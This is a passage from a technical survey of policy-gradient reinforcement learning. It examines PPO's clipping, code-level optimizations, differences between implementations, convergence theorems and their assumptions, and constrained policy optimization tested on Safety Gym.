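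The PPO paper's case for clipping is experimental. Schulman and colleagues trained agents on seven simulated robot tasks for a million steps, with three random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best adaptive KL penalty 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. With no clipping or penalty, the average was −0.39, pulled below zero by a very bad result on the half-cheetah task. They tried several clip widths and penalties but left the other settings unchanged, so they never tuned the learning rate for the version without clipping or a penalty.

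### Nine code-level optimizations

Engstrom and colleagues compared the PPO paper with OpenAI's published code and found nine "code-level optimizations" that the paper leaves out or barely mentions. Four change the training data by dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, clipping rewards to a fixed range, normalizing observations, and clipping observations. Two concern the networks, which use tanh activations and start from orthogonal weights scaled layer by layer. The other three change the updates by clipping changes in the value network's predictions, gradually lowering the learning rate on some tasks, and limiting the overall size of the gradient.

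Some of these changes take the program further from the theory. TRPO's theorem assumes a fixed reward function, but reward scaling divides rewards by a number that changes during training. Reward clipping can also change which policy is best.

The researchers had enough computing power to test every combination of four optimizations: value clipping, reward scaling, initialization and annealing (gradually lowering the learning rate). For each of the 16 combinations, they trained humanoid and walker agents with several learning rates and five seeds, and kept the best learning rate. Reward scaling, initialization and annealing each had a significant effect, and the best scores needed all three.

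"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" separates the effects of code-level optimizations from those of the algorithms. PPO-M is PPO without the optimizations, and TRPO+ is TRPO with them. PPO-NoClip keeps the optimizations but removes the clipping. The table gives average rewards with 95% confidence intervals, each computed from at least 80 agents.

| Algorithm | Restraint | Optimizations | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
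|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | clipping | standard set | 3,292 (3,157–3,426) | 2,513 (2,391–2,632) | 806 (785–827) |
| PPO-M | clipping | none | 2,735 (2,602–2,866) | 2,142 (2,008–2,279) | 674 (656–695) |
| TRPO | KL limit | none | 2,791 (2,709–2,873) | 2,043 (1,948–2,136) | 586 (576–596) |
| TRPO+ | KL limit | chosen by search | 3,050 (2,976–3,126) | 2,466 (2,381–2,549) | 1,030 (979–1,083) |
| PPO-NoClip | none | chosen by search | 2,867 (2,701–3,024) | 2,371 (2,316–2,424) | 831 (798–869) |

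On the hopper task, the optimizations raise PPO's reward by 17% and TRPO's by 21%, while switching between PPO and TRPO changes it by at most 99 points. Without the optimizations, PPO does not consistently outperform TRPO. Most of PPO's apparent advantage therefore came from optimizations that the TRPO code lacked.

Engstrom and colleagues also conclude that the core algorithm has no significant effect once the optimizations are the same, but their confidence intervals don't quite support this. PPO is clearly ahead of TRPO+ on the walker task and clearly behind it on the humanoid task. The tuning was also unequal, because they searched for the best optimizations for TRPO+ and PPO-NoClip but gave PPO the standard set. They also added a schedule for the KL limit to TRPO+.

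*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) extended this kind of study to more than 250,000 experiments in five simulated environments. Performance depended surprisingly heavily on the distribution of actions before training, which a theorem about updates does not cover.

### Broken ratios and a steady average

Engstrom and colleagues also measured how far each update moved the policy. In both PPO and PPO-M, the maximum ratio in the batch consistently exceeded the clip bound, but the average KL divergence stayed under control relative to the limit of 0.07 tuned for TRPO on the humanoid. TRPO kept its average KL within its limit, almost always on fresh data too. Its ratios also left the clip interval, but TRPO isn't designed to keep them there.

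A high maximum ratio is not necessarily dangerous. If an action's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.004, its ratio is 4, but its probability has changed by only 0.003. The average KL divergence is closer to what the theorems use, and by that measure PPO stayed near its old policy. However, a KL divergence of 0.07 is about 1,400 times the largest limit at which the average-divergence bound could guarantee an improvement with γ = 0.99.

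The optimizations also affected KL divergence. PPO's average peaked halfway through training and then fell, while PPO-M's kept rising, although both maximized the same clipped objective. Learning-rate annealing may explain the fall because it makes later steps smaller, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

### Better value estimates with plain policy gradient

In their 2025 paper on value estimation, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*) propose that PPO does well because it trains its value network more, rather than because of clipping. They first compared two versions of PPO on the hopper task. The standard version, which makes ten passes over each batch, consistently broke the ratio bound. A version with one pass respected the bound but earned less reward.

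The number of passes also changes how much the value network learns. With 2,048 samples in minibatches of 64, ten passes give it 320 gradient steps per batch, and one pass gives it 32. Plain policy gradient, the older method without a surrogate ratio or clipping, normally gives it one. But fewer passes mean fewer policy updates too, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of training the value network less from the effect of updating the policy less.

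A cleaner experiment kept one policy update per batch and varied only the number of value updates. As the number rose, the value errors shrank and plain policy gradient improved, levelling off at about 50 value updates. It then matched PPO on the half-cheetah, hopper and walker, and beat it on the ant and the humanoid. In a related test, where λ is a setting that trades bias against noise in the advantage estimates, the average rewards and standard deviations were:

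| Algorithm | λ | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient, more value updates | 0.95 | 2,602 ± 232 | 3,458 ± 647 | 4,929 ± 807 |
| Plain policy gradient, more value updates | 1 | 2,323 ± 436 | 3,124 ± 988 | 4,381 ± 222 |
| PPO | 0.95 | 1,965 ± 478 | 2,528 ± 507 | 4,489 ± 2,700 |
| PPO | 1 | 1,611 ± 541 | 1,432 ± 612 | 2,604 ± 1,238 |

The hopper and walker agents trained for 5 million steps and the half-cheetah for 10 million. Changing λ reduced PPO's reward by more than 40% on the walker and half-cheetah, but reduced plain policy gradient's by only about 10%. PPO's learning curves also dropped after 2 million steps on the walker and the ant, while plain policy gradient kept improving. These are averages over five runs, as are TRPO's published curves.

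PPO was not at its best in this comparison, because Wang and colleagues ran it without reward scaling or annealing, two of the optimizations that Engstrom and colleagues had found necessary for its top scores. On the ant and humanoid, PPO did much better with larger minibatches and two passes, so its defeat there partly reflects poor settings. The tasks were all continuous control, and Wang and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to language models. Value training also cannot explain everything, because all five variants in the earlier table trained their value networks for ten passes and their results still differed.

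### Clipping as a rule of thumb

Defenders of PPO can argue that clipping is useful even without a theorem behind it, as many engineering rules are. It takes a few lines of code and lets a program learn from the same data many times without changing the policy too much. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that clipping makes better use of data but sometimes reduces robustness. On the walker task, PPO-NoClip scored 425 points lower than PPO, even after a search over its optimizations.

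The published settings help explain why removing the clip severely hurt performance in 2017 but was mostly harmless in 2020. Engstrom and colleagues' search gave PPO-NoClip policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's. A lower learning rate limits how far the policy moves, which is much of the purpose of clipping. The 2017 version without clipping, which scored −0.39, had no limit on policy changes and kept a learning rate suited to the clipped version.

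Other replacements for clipping also limit how far the policy moves. In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) removed the clip and instead stopped training on each batch at a suitable point. They report significantly better results than PPO across many continuous control tasks. Plain policy gradient makes only one policy update per batch, and its ratios stayed within the clip interval on the hopper. Because all the successful methods limit the policy's movement, these experiments support limiting it in general but don't show that the clipped objective is special.

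*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) notes that modern implementations often combine clipping with early stopping when the measured KL divergence gets too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that PPO "does not make the policy update mathematically safe". PPO can still fail if the advantage estimates are wrong or if it trains for too long on old data.

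### How the network can defeat the clip

The effect of a given clip width also depends on the network. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues replaced PPO's policy network of two 64-unit layers with one that had layers of 400 and 300 units, and kept the other settings the same. The KL divergence of the updates was 33.5 times higher on average, and the hopper's final return fell from 2,790 to 61. They suggest that a larger network may need a different clip width or learning rate.

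In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) found a worse problem that develops during training. They measured the policy network's feature rank, which is the number of dimensions needed to capture 99% of the variation in its last hidden layer's outputs. The network uses these outputs, or features, to tell states apart. The rank declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight simulated robot settings (four tasks, each with two activation functions). Performance eventually collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four robot tasks.

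After a complete collapse, every unit in the layer is inactive and the network gives almost the same probability to every action in every state. The agent can't recover, because the network has also lost its ability to learn new outputs. More passes over each batch made the collapse occur sooner, but with long enough training it happened at every number of passes tested.

Clipping doesn't prevent such a drastic change, and Moalla and colleagues explain why with a network that has only one active unit left. Suppose the unit outputs 1 in state x and 0.5 in state y. Two actions each have probability 0.5 in both states, and the first has a positive advantage in both. Clipping removes the gradient from x when the first action's probability there reaches 0.6. The probability in y is then only about 0.55, so the samples from y keep raising the shared weight. By the time the probability in y reaches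 0.6, the probability in x has reached 0.69, which is 1.38 times its original value. Clipping each state separately works only if updates for one state barely affect the others, and this is less true when the network has fewer independent features.

In the Atari runs, the ratios below the clip interval fell much further around the collapse. Moalla and colleagues found no significant correlation between feature quality and the size of the violations while the features were healthy. They claim a causal link mainly for the period around the collapse, although the features deteriorate long before it.

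Their remedy, proximal feature optimization, adds a penalty for large changes between the old and new policies in the inputs to the last hidden layer's units. This reduced the ratio violations and ended the collapses in two games, Phoenix and NameThisGame. Sharing layers between the policy and value networks also helped in those games, where rewards are frequent, but made things worse in Gravitar, where they are rare. The networks were small and had no normalization layers, and the learning rate stayed constant, so the collapse may be less common with other designs. For the usual designs, it is the clearest sign that PPO doesn't deliver monotonic improvement, because the return keeps falling and doesn't recover.

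### Different programs with the same name

If small details of the code matter this much, two implementations of PPO may behave differently. Researchers first documented this problem for TRPO. In 2017, Henderson and colleagues ran three TRPO implementations with the same settings and got final returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on the half-cheetah task. On the hopper task, the returns were 2,674, 1,303 and 2,828, so the worst implementation on one task was the best on the other. The researchers also split ten runs of one implementation into two groups of five that differed only in their random seeds, and the groups' average learning curves were very different.

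In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested five popular PPO implementations on 56 Atari games, with matching settings and five agents per game. Half of the agents trained with Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI's original Baselines scored higher than a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of those trained with RLlib and Tianshou.

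The three better implementations performed about equally well overall but differed significantly in nine games. In three of these, the difference arose because Baselines allowed longer episodes. When the researchers set the same limit for all three implementations, the Baselines score in Atlantis fell from about 2.1 million to 850,000, in line with the other two. The remaining six games are weaker evidence, because 56 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three significant differences by chance. However, the gap in ChopperCommand is hard to attribute to chance, since two implementations scored 5,519 and 6,057 and the third scored 914. After hearing of the results, the developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL found two more inconsistencies that might be responsible. One was value clipping, which is among the nine code-level optimizations.

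The low scores may have a more ordinary explanation. Tianshou's developers traced their library's low scores to a misleading code example in its repository, so users who set the program up differently might do much better. RLlib's developers had not responded to the report about PPO. But a flawed example still affects anyone who follows it. Hundal and colleagues identified 23 research papers that treated implementations as interchangeable. When they repeated an earlier study of a different algorithm, DDPG, with another implementation, two of its three conclusions changed.

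Results can vary between runs of the same program. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same PPO program 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, changing only the random seed. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the runs failed. A failed run does not necessarily violate the guarantee of monotonic improvement, because an agent that never learns may also never get worse. But a user who trains one agent cannot be sure of getting a good one, and the usual error bars can hide this. The standard error measures uncertainty about the average, and it shrinks as runs are added even if many of them fail. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles instead. They also found that normalizing the activations inside the network made PPO's results more consistent.

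Some recent comparisons control for differences in code from the start. *ANO* (2026), which proposes another replacement for clipping, implements PPO, TRPO and three newer methods in one codebase, with identical networks, data handling and advantage estimates.

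## Convergence proofs that include the neural network

Schulman and colleagues proposed PPO's clipping without a theorem to support it, and other researchers have since tried to prove one. These later proofs cover training over many updates, whereas TRPO's theorem only compares one policy with the next. Some also account for errors from the neural network, but they rely on assumptions about the network, data and optimizer that few PPO runs satisfy.

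### Wide networks and a regression step

*Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that a version of PPO with neural networks approaches the best possible policy. This version subtracts a KL penalty from the objective instead of clipping. If the policy could be any table of probabilities, this objective would have an exact solution, in which each action's old probability is multiplied by exp(Q/β) and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Here Q is the action's value and β is the penalty weight. If two equally likely actions have values of 1 and 0, and β is 2, their new probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38.

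A network can only approximate this solution, so the algorithm trains one network to estimate Q, then fits a second to the target policy by least-squares regression. The proof bounds the error of each step and adds up the errors over training. After K updates, the best policy so far falls short of the optimum by at most a constant divided by √K. The return may still fall between updates, so this is not monotonic improvement, and the user still has to find out which policy was best.

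The theorem assumes that:

- there are finitely many actions, and rewards have a fixed limit;
- both networks have the same width and starting weights, with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative;
- training changes only the weights into the hidden layer and keeps them within a fixed distance of their random starting values;
- a linearized version of the network can represent the true action values of every policy;
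- no policy concentrates its visits where a unit switches on or off;
- the program can sample states from the current policy's long-run distribution, and can also try actions chosen uniformly at random;
- the current policy visits the states that matter to the optimal policy often enough. The error terms contain ratios between the two policies' visits, and these become infinite if the current policy never reaches such a state.

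Very wide networks behave almost like linear models because training only has to change each unit's weights slightly. The network adds up its units' outputs and divides by √m, where m is the width. Each unit's weights start with a length of about 1. If training moves the network's weights by a total distance of 1, a typical unit's weights move by 1/√m, which is about an eighth of their length in a network of 64 units and a thousandth in a network of a million. Changes as small as a thousandth rarely switch a unit on or off, and as long as no unit switches, the output is linear in the weights. Fitting the network is then close to ordinary linear regression, which has no bad local optima.

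This linear behaviour also avoids some problems of real networks. The features barely change during training, so they cannot collapse in the way Moalla and colleagues observed. Schaul and colleagues also found much less policy churn in linear models.

To preserve the 1/√K rate over K updates, the policy network's width must grow at least as fast as K⁶. Liu and colleagues don't specify the constant factors, but if they were all 1, the 200 updates in the original TRPO hopper experiment would require a hidden layer of 64 trillion units. Even with perfect networks, the bound would become informative only after about 14,000 updates if there were two actions, γ were 0.99, rewards lay between −1 and 1, and the weights could move by a distance of 1. Liu and colleagues scale values to the same range as rewards, so no policy can be more than 2 below the optimum, and the bound doesn't drop below 2 until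 then.

### Mirror learning

Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, proved monotonic improvement for a large class of algorithms that includes PPO with its clipped objective. Each algorithm in this class has a drift, a penalty for moving away from the old policy in a given state. The drift is never negative, and it is zero and flat at the old policy, so a tiny change incurs almost no penalty. Each algorithm also has a neighbourhood, the set of policies that an update may choose from, which must include every policy within some small distance of the old one. Each update picks the policy in the neighbourhood that maximises advantage minus drift, averaged over states.

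TRPO has no drift, and its neighbourhood is the set of policies within the average KL limit. PPO's neighbourhood contains all policies, and its drift is the average of

max(0, (r − clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c))·A)

over the old policy's actions. With a ratio of 1.4, an advantage of +2 and a clip width of 0.2, the drift is (1.4 − 1.2) × 2 = 0.4. Subtracting this from r·A = 2.8 leaves 2.4, which is the clipped objective.

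The proof of monotonic improvement for PPO starts from the fact that the old policy scores zero in every state. If the new policy scored below zero in some state, replacing its row for that state with the old policy's would raise the total. But the new policy already has the highest possible total, so it must score at least zero in every state. Since the drift is never negative, the new policy's average advantage must also be at least zero in every state. Every term in the performance difference identity is then at least zero, and so is their sum, however often the new policy visits each state.

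Kuba and colleagues conclude that PPO's performance follows directly from its theoretical properties. However, their argument also works with no drift and no limit on the update, a special case they list that is textbook policy iteration. The guarantee comes from having exact advantages and being able to choose any policy in every state. Clipping is compatible with the guarantee but doesn't contribute to it, so the theorem can't explain why PPO did much better with clipping than without it in 2017.

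The argument does not hold for a sampled neural update. A network cannot restore one state's old action probabilities without affecting other states, so the policy with the best average may do worse in some states to do better in others. PPO also takes a limited number of gradient steps instead of finding the maximum, and it uses estimated advantages.

The data may also lack the actions that matter. The theorem does not cover the careless delivery robot, which had the highest possible clipped score but a lower return. The mirror learning form of PPO requires the old policy to give every action some probability, and the old robot never hurried on the ramp. If it had hurried on one in a thousand visits to the ramp, the exact objective would penalize the careless policy heavily, because clipping does not limit the penalty for making a bad action more likely. But the robot takes the ramp on only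 one trip in ten, so it would hurry about once in 10,000 trips. A batch of 2,048 steps has an 83% chance of containing no such trip, and without one the sampled objective would barely discourage hurrying.

Kuba and colleagues tested several drifts and neighbourhoods on a one-step game, a line of five states and a five-by-five grid, with one random seed each. The returns rose steadily, as the theorem requires. They also argue that PPO with an adaptive KL penalty failed because changing the penalty weight makes the drift discontinuous. A fixed weight, they say, satisfies the theory. But in the original PPO experiments, the best adaptive penalty did slightly better than the best fixed one.

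### Theorems about clipped PPO

In *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) extended the regression approach to clipping. Their algorithm improves the clipped objective directly over action probabilities, then fits a wide network to the result. The best policy found in T updates again approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√T. The clip width changes only the constant factor, because it determines how many of the inner steps have any effect, not their size. Huang and colleagues name the finite action set and the large network width as limitations.

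The usual PPO implementation skips the regression and follows the gradient of the clipped objective. Jin, Li and Wang (2024), in *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip*, analysed this procedure, including several gradient steps per batch. They assume finitely many states and actions, action probabilities that vary smoothly with the parameters, and suitably shrinking learning rates. Under these assumptions, PPO approaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the return is zero, up to an error that depends on the bias in the samples and advantages. This is weaker than global optimality, because a stationary point may be a poor policy that no small change improves.

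*Non-Asymptotic Global Convergence of PPO-Clip* (2025) recovers global optimality by leaving out sampling and the value network. It covers a softmax policy with a KL divergence penalty. With one direction of the KL divergence, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per update. With the other, the paper proves convergence to a stationary point and shows this fast rate only near that point.

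*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to the repeated passes over reshuffled minibatches that PPO implementations use. It treats PPO as ordinary policy gradient followed by extra steps on old data. The first step follows the true gradient, and the error of later steps grows at most in proportion to the distance from the parameters that collected the data. If the learning rate is very low, these extra steps can speed up learning without new data. However, the clipping analysed in the paper drops every sample whose probability ratio leaves the clipping interval, while PPO keeps those whose gradient would correct a move in the wrong direction. Döring and colleagues also assume a uniform bound on the bias of the advantage estimates, and they describe their constants as "huge".

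*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* covers a value network that learns at the same time as the policy. With suitable settings, the average squared gradient and the value network's error both shrink as T^(−2/5). The theorem assumes that the value network can represent the true values and that its training problem is well behaved near the solution. It also assumes a minimum probability for every action and a KL limit at every step, which clipping does not ensure.

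This bound is vacuous at common settings, such as episodes of 1,000 steps, a clip width of 0.2 and a KL limit of 0.01. The squared gradient of the return cannot exceed G²A², where G is the largest gradient of an action's log-probability and A is the largest advantage. At these settings, the bound's terms for clipping and policy drift alone add up to about 352G²A². They fall below G²A² only for KL limits under about 0.00003, which is close to the largest limits at which the TRPO bounds could guarantee an improvement.

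Two theorems from November 2026 give conditions for controlling the clipped objective. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves convergence for policies built on fixed features by limiting the probability ratios so that a wide enough clip would never take effect. The batch must grow with the number of parameters and the number of gradient steps. With 8,206 parameters, as in TRPO's walking robot, and 320 steps, the batch would need about 110 million samples. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps the clip active and proves that the smallest squared gradient over K updates falls in proportion to 1/K. It uses exact averages instead of samples and assumes that each update maximizes the clipped objective over a set of nearby policies.

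### The assumptions and a standard PPO run

A typical PPO run for a simulated robot trains a policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units. It uses the Adam optimizer and makes ten passes over each batch of 2,048 steps.

| Assumption | Needed by | Standard run |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many actions | Liu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, Döring and colleagues | Continuous actions, such as joint torques |
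| One hidden layer, far wider than usual | Liu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues | Two hidden layers of 64 units |
| Weights stay near their starting values | Liu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues | No such limit |
| Exact maximum over all policies | Kuba and colleagues | 320 gradient steps on one network |
| Plain gradient steps | Jin and colleagues, Döring and colleagues | Adam, which adds momentum and rescales each weight's step |
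| Exact advantages, or a uniform limit on their bias | Kuba and colleagues, Döring and colleagues | No known limit; Ilyas and colleagues measured value errors of about 50% |
| Minimum action probability and a KL limit at every step | *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* | Neither, though some programs stop early when the measured KL divergence is high |

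The newer theorems handle the ten passes better than any other part of the run. No theorem in the table covers the whole run, so they all fail the first test.

### Whether the theory predicts success

The theorems can still show that an update rule is sound in principle. The proofs establish that, in their settings, PPO does not fail when it has accurate values and plenty of data. Better networks could not fix such a failure. The proofs also show which errors matter. Huang and colleagues suggest that their result should carry over to ordinary networks if the approximation errors stay small.

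Working on a proof can also improve the algorithm. While adapting their proof to episodes of limited length, Döring and colleagues noticed a flaw in how PPO averages short-range and long-range advantage estimates. Near the end of an episode, the usual formula puts all the leftover weight on the longest estimate. After they rescaled the weights, PPO learned to land a simulated spacecraft substantially faster, on average over 20 seeds.

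But these theorems do not predict which runs will fail. Their conditions are sufficient for convergence, and breaking them does not establish divergence, as noted in the analysis with a learned value network. Most successful PPO runs break them too. In Tanaka and Mahmood's pendulum experiment, the failed and successful runs differed only in their random seeds, so checking assumptions about the task and the algorithm would give the same result for every run.

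Differences between tasks may be easier to predict. In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) built exact tables for 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks, so they could compute theoretical bounds on the amount of data needed and compare them with the results of PPO and DQN. Earlier bounds correlated poorly with success. Deep reinforcement learning tended to succeed when the best action was also the one that would earn the most if the agent acted at random afterwards, and this simpler property was a better predictor than the earlier bounds.

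The effective horizon generalizes this property. It is roughly the number of steps an agent must look ahead to find the best action if it uses random play to judge what comes later. At the delivery robot's junction, random play makes the ramp worth 0.9 and the corridor 1, so looking one step ahead wrongly favours the corridor. Looking two steps ahead reveals the slow delivery, worth 1.8. Bounds based on the effective horizon matched the performance of PPO and DQN more closely than the earlier bounds.

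These bounds apply to a simple search algorithm that uses random play, so their success with PPO is an empirical finding, not a guarantee. Computing the effective horizon exactly requires a full table of the environment, which is rarely available for a new task. The effective horizon is also a property of the task, so it is the same for the pendulum runs that failed and those that succeeded.

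## Constrained policy optimization and safety limits during training

A robot that works near people has to avoid hurting them while it is learning, and a steadily rising return doesn't ensure that. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends TRPO with a limit on expected cost. They claimed guarantees for "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". In 2019, CPO faced a much harder test on a larger set of tasks.

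### A limit on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions to a reinforcement learning problem. Like the reward, a cost function assigns a number to every step. The expected cost J_C(π) is the discounted total that policy π collects on average, and π satisfies the constraint if J_C(π) is at most a limit d. The agent must find the policy with the highest return among those that satisfy every constraint.

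Suppose people walk on the delivery robot's ramp, and the robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever it hurries there. The cost comes one step after the junction, so it is discounted to 0.9. A limit of 0.09 therefore lets the robot hurry on one trip in ten.

The designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but the right penalty is hard to guess. On one task with a four-legged robot, Achiam and colleagues found that a penalty weight of 1 produced agents with high rewards but very high costs. With a weight of 5, they avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward.

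CPO predicts a new policy's expected cost the same way TRPO predicts its return. It adds up cost advantages, weighted by how often the old policy visits each state. The delivery robot's old policy never hurries, so its expected cost is 0, and hurrying has a cost advantage of 1. The careless policy hurries half the time on the ramp, where the old policy's weight is 0.09, so its predicted cost is 0.045, half the limit. But the careless policy's own weight on the ramp is 0.81, so its true expected cost is 0.405, or 4.5 times the limit. The error is much smaller when the policy changes only slightly. If the robot follows the careless policy in each state only 10% of the time, the predicted cost is 0.0045 and the true cost is 0.0081.

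### The guaranteed update and the practical one

Achiam and colleagues first describe an update that provably stays within the limit. Let L(π′) be the predicted change in return, L_C(π′) the predicted change in expected cost, and D the average KL divergence between the policies. The update chooses the policy π′ that solves

maximize L(π′) − α√D subject to J_C(π) + L_C(π′) + β√D ≤ d.

If β is at least √2·γε_C/(1 − γ)², the left-hand side of the constraint is an upper bound on the new policy's true expected cost. Here ε_C is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. Any policy that satisfies the constraint therefore stays within the cost limit. If the old policy was within the limit, it also satisfies the constraint, because the penalty is zero when the policy doesn't change. The program therefore always has a feasible solution, and every later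 policy is safe as long as the first one is.

However, the steps are tiny. At γ = 0.99, β is about 14,000ε_C. If the current expected cost is 5 below the limit and ε_C is 0.1, an update with no predicted change in cost can have an average KL divergence of at most 0.000013, nearly 800 times smaller than the usual TRPO limit of 0.01.

CPO removes both penalties and uses a trust region instead:

maximize L(π′) subject to J_C(π) + L_C(π′) ≤ d and D ≤ δ.

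The predicted cost now has to meet the limit, but the true cost may not. Achiam and colleagues' Proposition 2 bounds the excess:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε_C/(1 − γ)².

"Constrained Policy Optimization" describes CPO as a method that "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training". That is true of the penalty-based update, but the experiments used the trust region version, which the abstract describes more accurately as offering "near-constraint satisfaction".

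The excess cost that the proposition permits does not build up from one update to the next, because the bound starts from the fixed limit d each time. The corresponding bound on the return is weaker in this respect, since it permits a new loss at every update and the losses can add up.

### How large the permitted excess is

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still describes CPO as an algorithm that bounds the worst-case violation at each update. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that bound is about 1,400ε_C. If an unsafe step has a cost of 1 and a safe step has a cost of 0, the discounted total cost is at most 100, even if every step is unsafe. The bound therefore rules out nothing unless ε_C is below about 0.07.

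A small change in a single state can push ε_C above that. If an update moves 10% of the probability in one state to an action that leads to one extra unsafe step, ε_C is at least 0.1, and the bound permits an excess of 140.

As with the return, the performance difference identity alone gives a tighter bound than Proposition 2 unless the KL limit is below about 0.00005. If the old policy was within the cost limit, the new one exceeds it by at most 100ε_C, whatever the step size.

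Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which makes the problem worse because the permitted excess rises to about 5,600ε_C, while the largest possible total only doubles to 200.

### One CPO update

The program runs the current policy and estimates four quantities from the data. Two are gradients, g for the return and b for the cost. The third is the matrix F from TRPO. The fourth is c, the current expected cost minus the limit. With the same straight-line and quadratic approximations as TRPO, the program then looks for the parameter change x that solves

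maximize gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀFx ≤ δ.

The solution is x = F⁻¹(g − νb)/λ, where λ sets the length of the step and ν is the weight on cost. With one constraint, λ and ν can be calculated from a formula, so the update takes little compute even for a network with thousands of parameters. CPO computes ν from scratch at each update, whereas Lagrangian methods adjust it gradually.

A policy with two parameters shows the possible cases. Let F be the identity matrix and δ = 0.01, so a step can be at most 0.141 long. Let g = (1, 1) and b = (2, 0), so increasing either parameter raises the return, but only increasing the first raises the cost. The cost limit is 25.

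| Expected cost now | Step | Predicted cost afterwards | Predicted change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.0 | (0.10, 0.10) | 24.2 | +0.20 |
| 24.9 | (0.05, 0.13) | 25.0 | +0.18 |
| 25.2 | (−0.10, 0.10) | 25.0 | 0 |
| 25.5 | (−0.14, 0) | 25.2 | −0.14 |

In the first row, the limit is too far away to affect the update, so CPO takes an ordinary TRPO step. In the second and third rows, it gives up some return to meet the limit. In the last row, no step inside the trust region brings the predicted cost down to 25, so CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores the return and reduces the cost as fast as possible. It may take several of these steps to bring the policy back under the limit. Proposition 2 does not cover them, because it assumes that the constrained problem has a solution.

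Finally, CPO runs a line search like TRPO's that also checks the estimated cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a check on "the local reward and cost approximations", so, as in TRPO, it can't detect errors in those approximations. It would accept the careless delivery robot's predicted cost of 0.045 and reject that policy only for its KL divergence.

CPO's guarantee fails the first test of survival for the same reasons as TRPO's. Proposition 2 assumes exact cost advantages and an exact solution, but the implementation estimates the advantages from samples and solves a problem that uses a linear approximation.

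### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues trained three simulated agents: a point mass, a four-legged ant and a simple humanoid. All three ran the Circle task, in which the agent earns reward for running around a large circle but incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a strip narrower than the circle. The ant's circle had a radius of 10, and the strip extended 3 to either side of the centre. The point mass and the ant also ran the Gather task, in which the agent collects apples and must avoid bombs. The point-mass experiments used five random seeds and the others ten.

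CPO kept the average constraint value close to the limit in all five experiments, and almost exactly at the limit in the two point-mass experiments. TRPO, which ignored the constraints, exceeded the limits. A Lagrangian method usually satisfied them by the end of training but not throughout. Its constraint value on Ant-Circle rose sharply at around iteration 350, when the ant learned to run.

Except in Point-Gather, the agents had extra protection that isn't part of the proposition. The program constrained the cost plus a safety margin, a technique called cost shaping. The margin was a second network's prediction of the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. The published learning curves show the shaped cost. Since the margin is never negative, an agent that keeps the shaped cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it.

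Achiam and colleagues also trained agents without the margin and measured the true cost. The margin almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, but CPO nearly satisfied the limits even without it. The core update therefore worked well on these tasks even though its bound was vacuous.

For the ant and the humanoid, the parameter λ in the cost advantage estimates had to be below 1. With λ = 1, the program substantially overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. The researchers tried three values and found a good one.

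### The Safety Gym retest

The main retest came from OpenAI. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a collection of simulated tasks with separate rewards and costs. A robot (a point, a car or a four-legged "Doggo") has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Each pairing of robot and task has two constrained levels, the second with more hazards, for a total of 18 environments. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't memorize a safe route.

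Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, on average. They trained agents with three seeds per environment, for 10 million steps with the point and the car and 100 million with Doggo. They scaled the results so that unconstrained PPO scores 1. A violation of 0 means the final agent met the limit, and 1 means it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did. If PPO had 150 unsafe steps per episode, for example, a violation of 0.593 would mean about 99.

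| Algorithm | Return | Violation at the end | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
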